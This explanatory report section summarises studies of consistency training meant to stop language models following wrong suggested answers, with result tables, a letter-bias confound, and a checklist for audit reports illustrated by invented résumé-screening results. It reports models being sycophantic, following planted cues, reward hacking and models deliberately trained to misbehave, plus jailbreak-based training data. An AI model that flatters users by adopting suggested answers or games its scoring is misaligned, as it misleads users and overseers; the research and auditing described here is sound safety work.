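Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four methods. They always placed the cue before the question during training, then moved it to other positions and measured how much less often a wrong suggestion overturned a correct answer. The table gives the reduction for Llama.

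| What the training matches | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Activations | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Attention patterns | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| How often the model picks the suggested option | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

An auditor who tested only the original position would have found a large improvement with every method. When the same sentence was moved to the end of the prompt, two of the methods had almost no effect and matching answers made the problem worse. Training with the cue in several positions extended the benefit to the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit at the front.

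After training to match answers, both models also became more likely to follow a different kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option. For Llama, the rate rose from 51% to 74%.

One apparent success came partly from the model favouring one letter. After training to match how often it picked the suggested option, Gemma answered "D" to 54% of questions without a cue. A model that always answers "D" appears to resist every suggestion of another letter. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted every wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose correct answer was the letter the model favoured. The measured reduction in cue-following just after the options then fell from 54% to 18%.

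Gupta and colleagues also tested correct suggestions, using questions that the models got wrong without help. Before training, the models followed correct suggestions 58–66% of the time and wrong ones 56–59% of the time. After training, they followed correct suggestions 5–24% of the time and wrong ones 4–17% of the time. Gupta and colleagues count the lost help as a failure of the repair. Whether it is a failure depends on the specification, because the suggestions came with no reasons, and a model that ignores them is doing what it was trained to do. The original models also barely distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones, so they had little ability to tell them apart that training could remove. But a developer who wants the model to learn from a knowledgeable user has to test that separately. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which suggestions were right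 half the time during training and models were rewarded only for correct answers. Those models still did well when the suggestion was right.

Consistency training can also strengthen bad behaviour that a model already shows consistently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested it on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The training suppressed some faults, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but made sycophancy worse. The paper recommends reducing sycophancy before consistency training and searching for new faults afterwards. Irpan and colleagues avoided part of the problem by keeping only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the same request without the jailbreak.

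### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge a passed audit only if its report describes the tests. The table shows what to include, using invented results for a repaired model that screens job applications.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Changes tested | Name, hobby, layout and order of sections, alone and in every combination |
| Source inputs | 600 résumés, none used in the repair, with 32 comparisons each (19,200 pairs, gap 0.5) |
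| Oracle checks | Three recruiters examined 200 pairs, and a majority judged the applicants equally qualified in 196 |
| Noise baseline | 3% of decisions changed when the auditor reran the same résumé |
| Controls | Name swaps flipped 64% of decisions by a model trained to use names, and 4% by one trained without them |
| Held-out changes | The repair used name swaps only, and the flip rate was 4% for new names but 11% for hobbies |
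| Required sensitivities | Deleting a compulsory licence led to rejection in 91% of cases before the repair and 74% after it |

In this example, the repair worked for names, including new ones, but didn't carry over to hobbies. It also made the model worse at detecting a missing licence. Reporting only the flip rate for names would have made the repair look like a success.

The team could now train the model to ignore hobbies too. Hobbies would then no longer be a held-out change, so the next audit would need a different one, new résumés, and another test of the missing licence.
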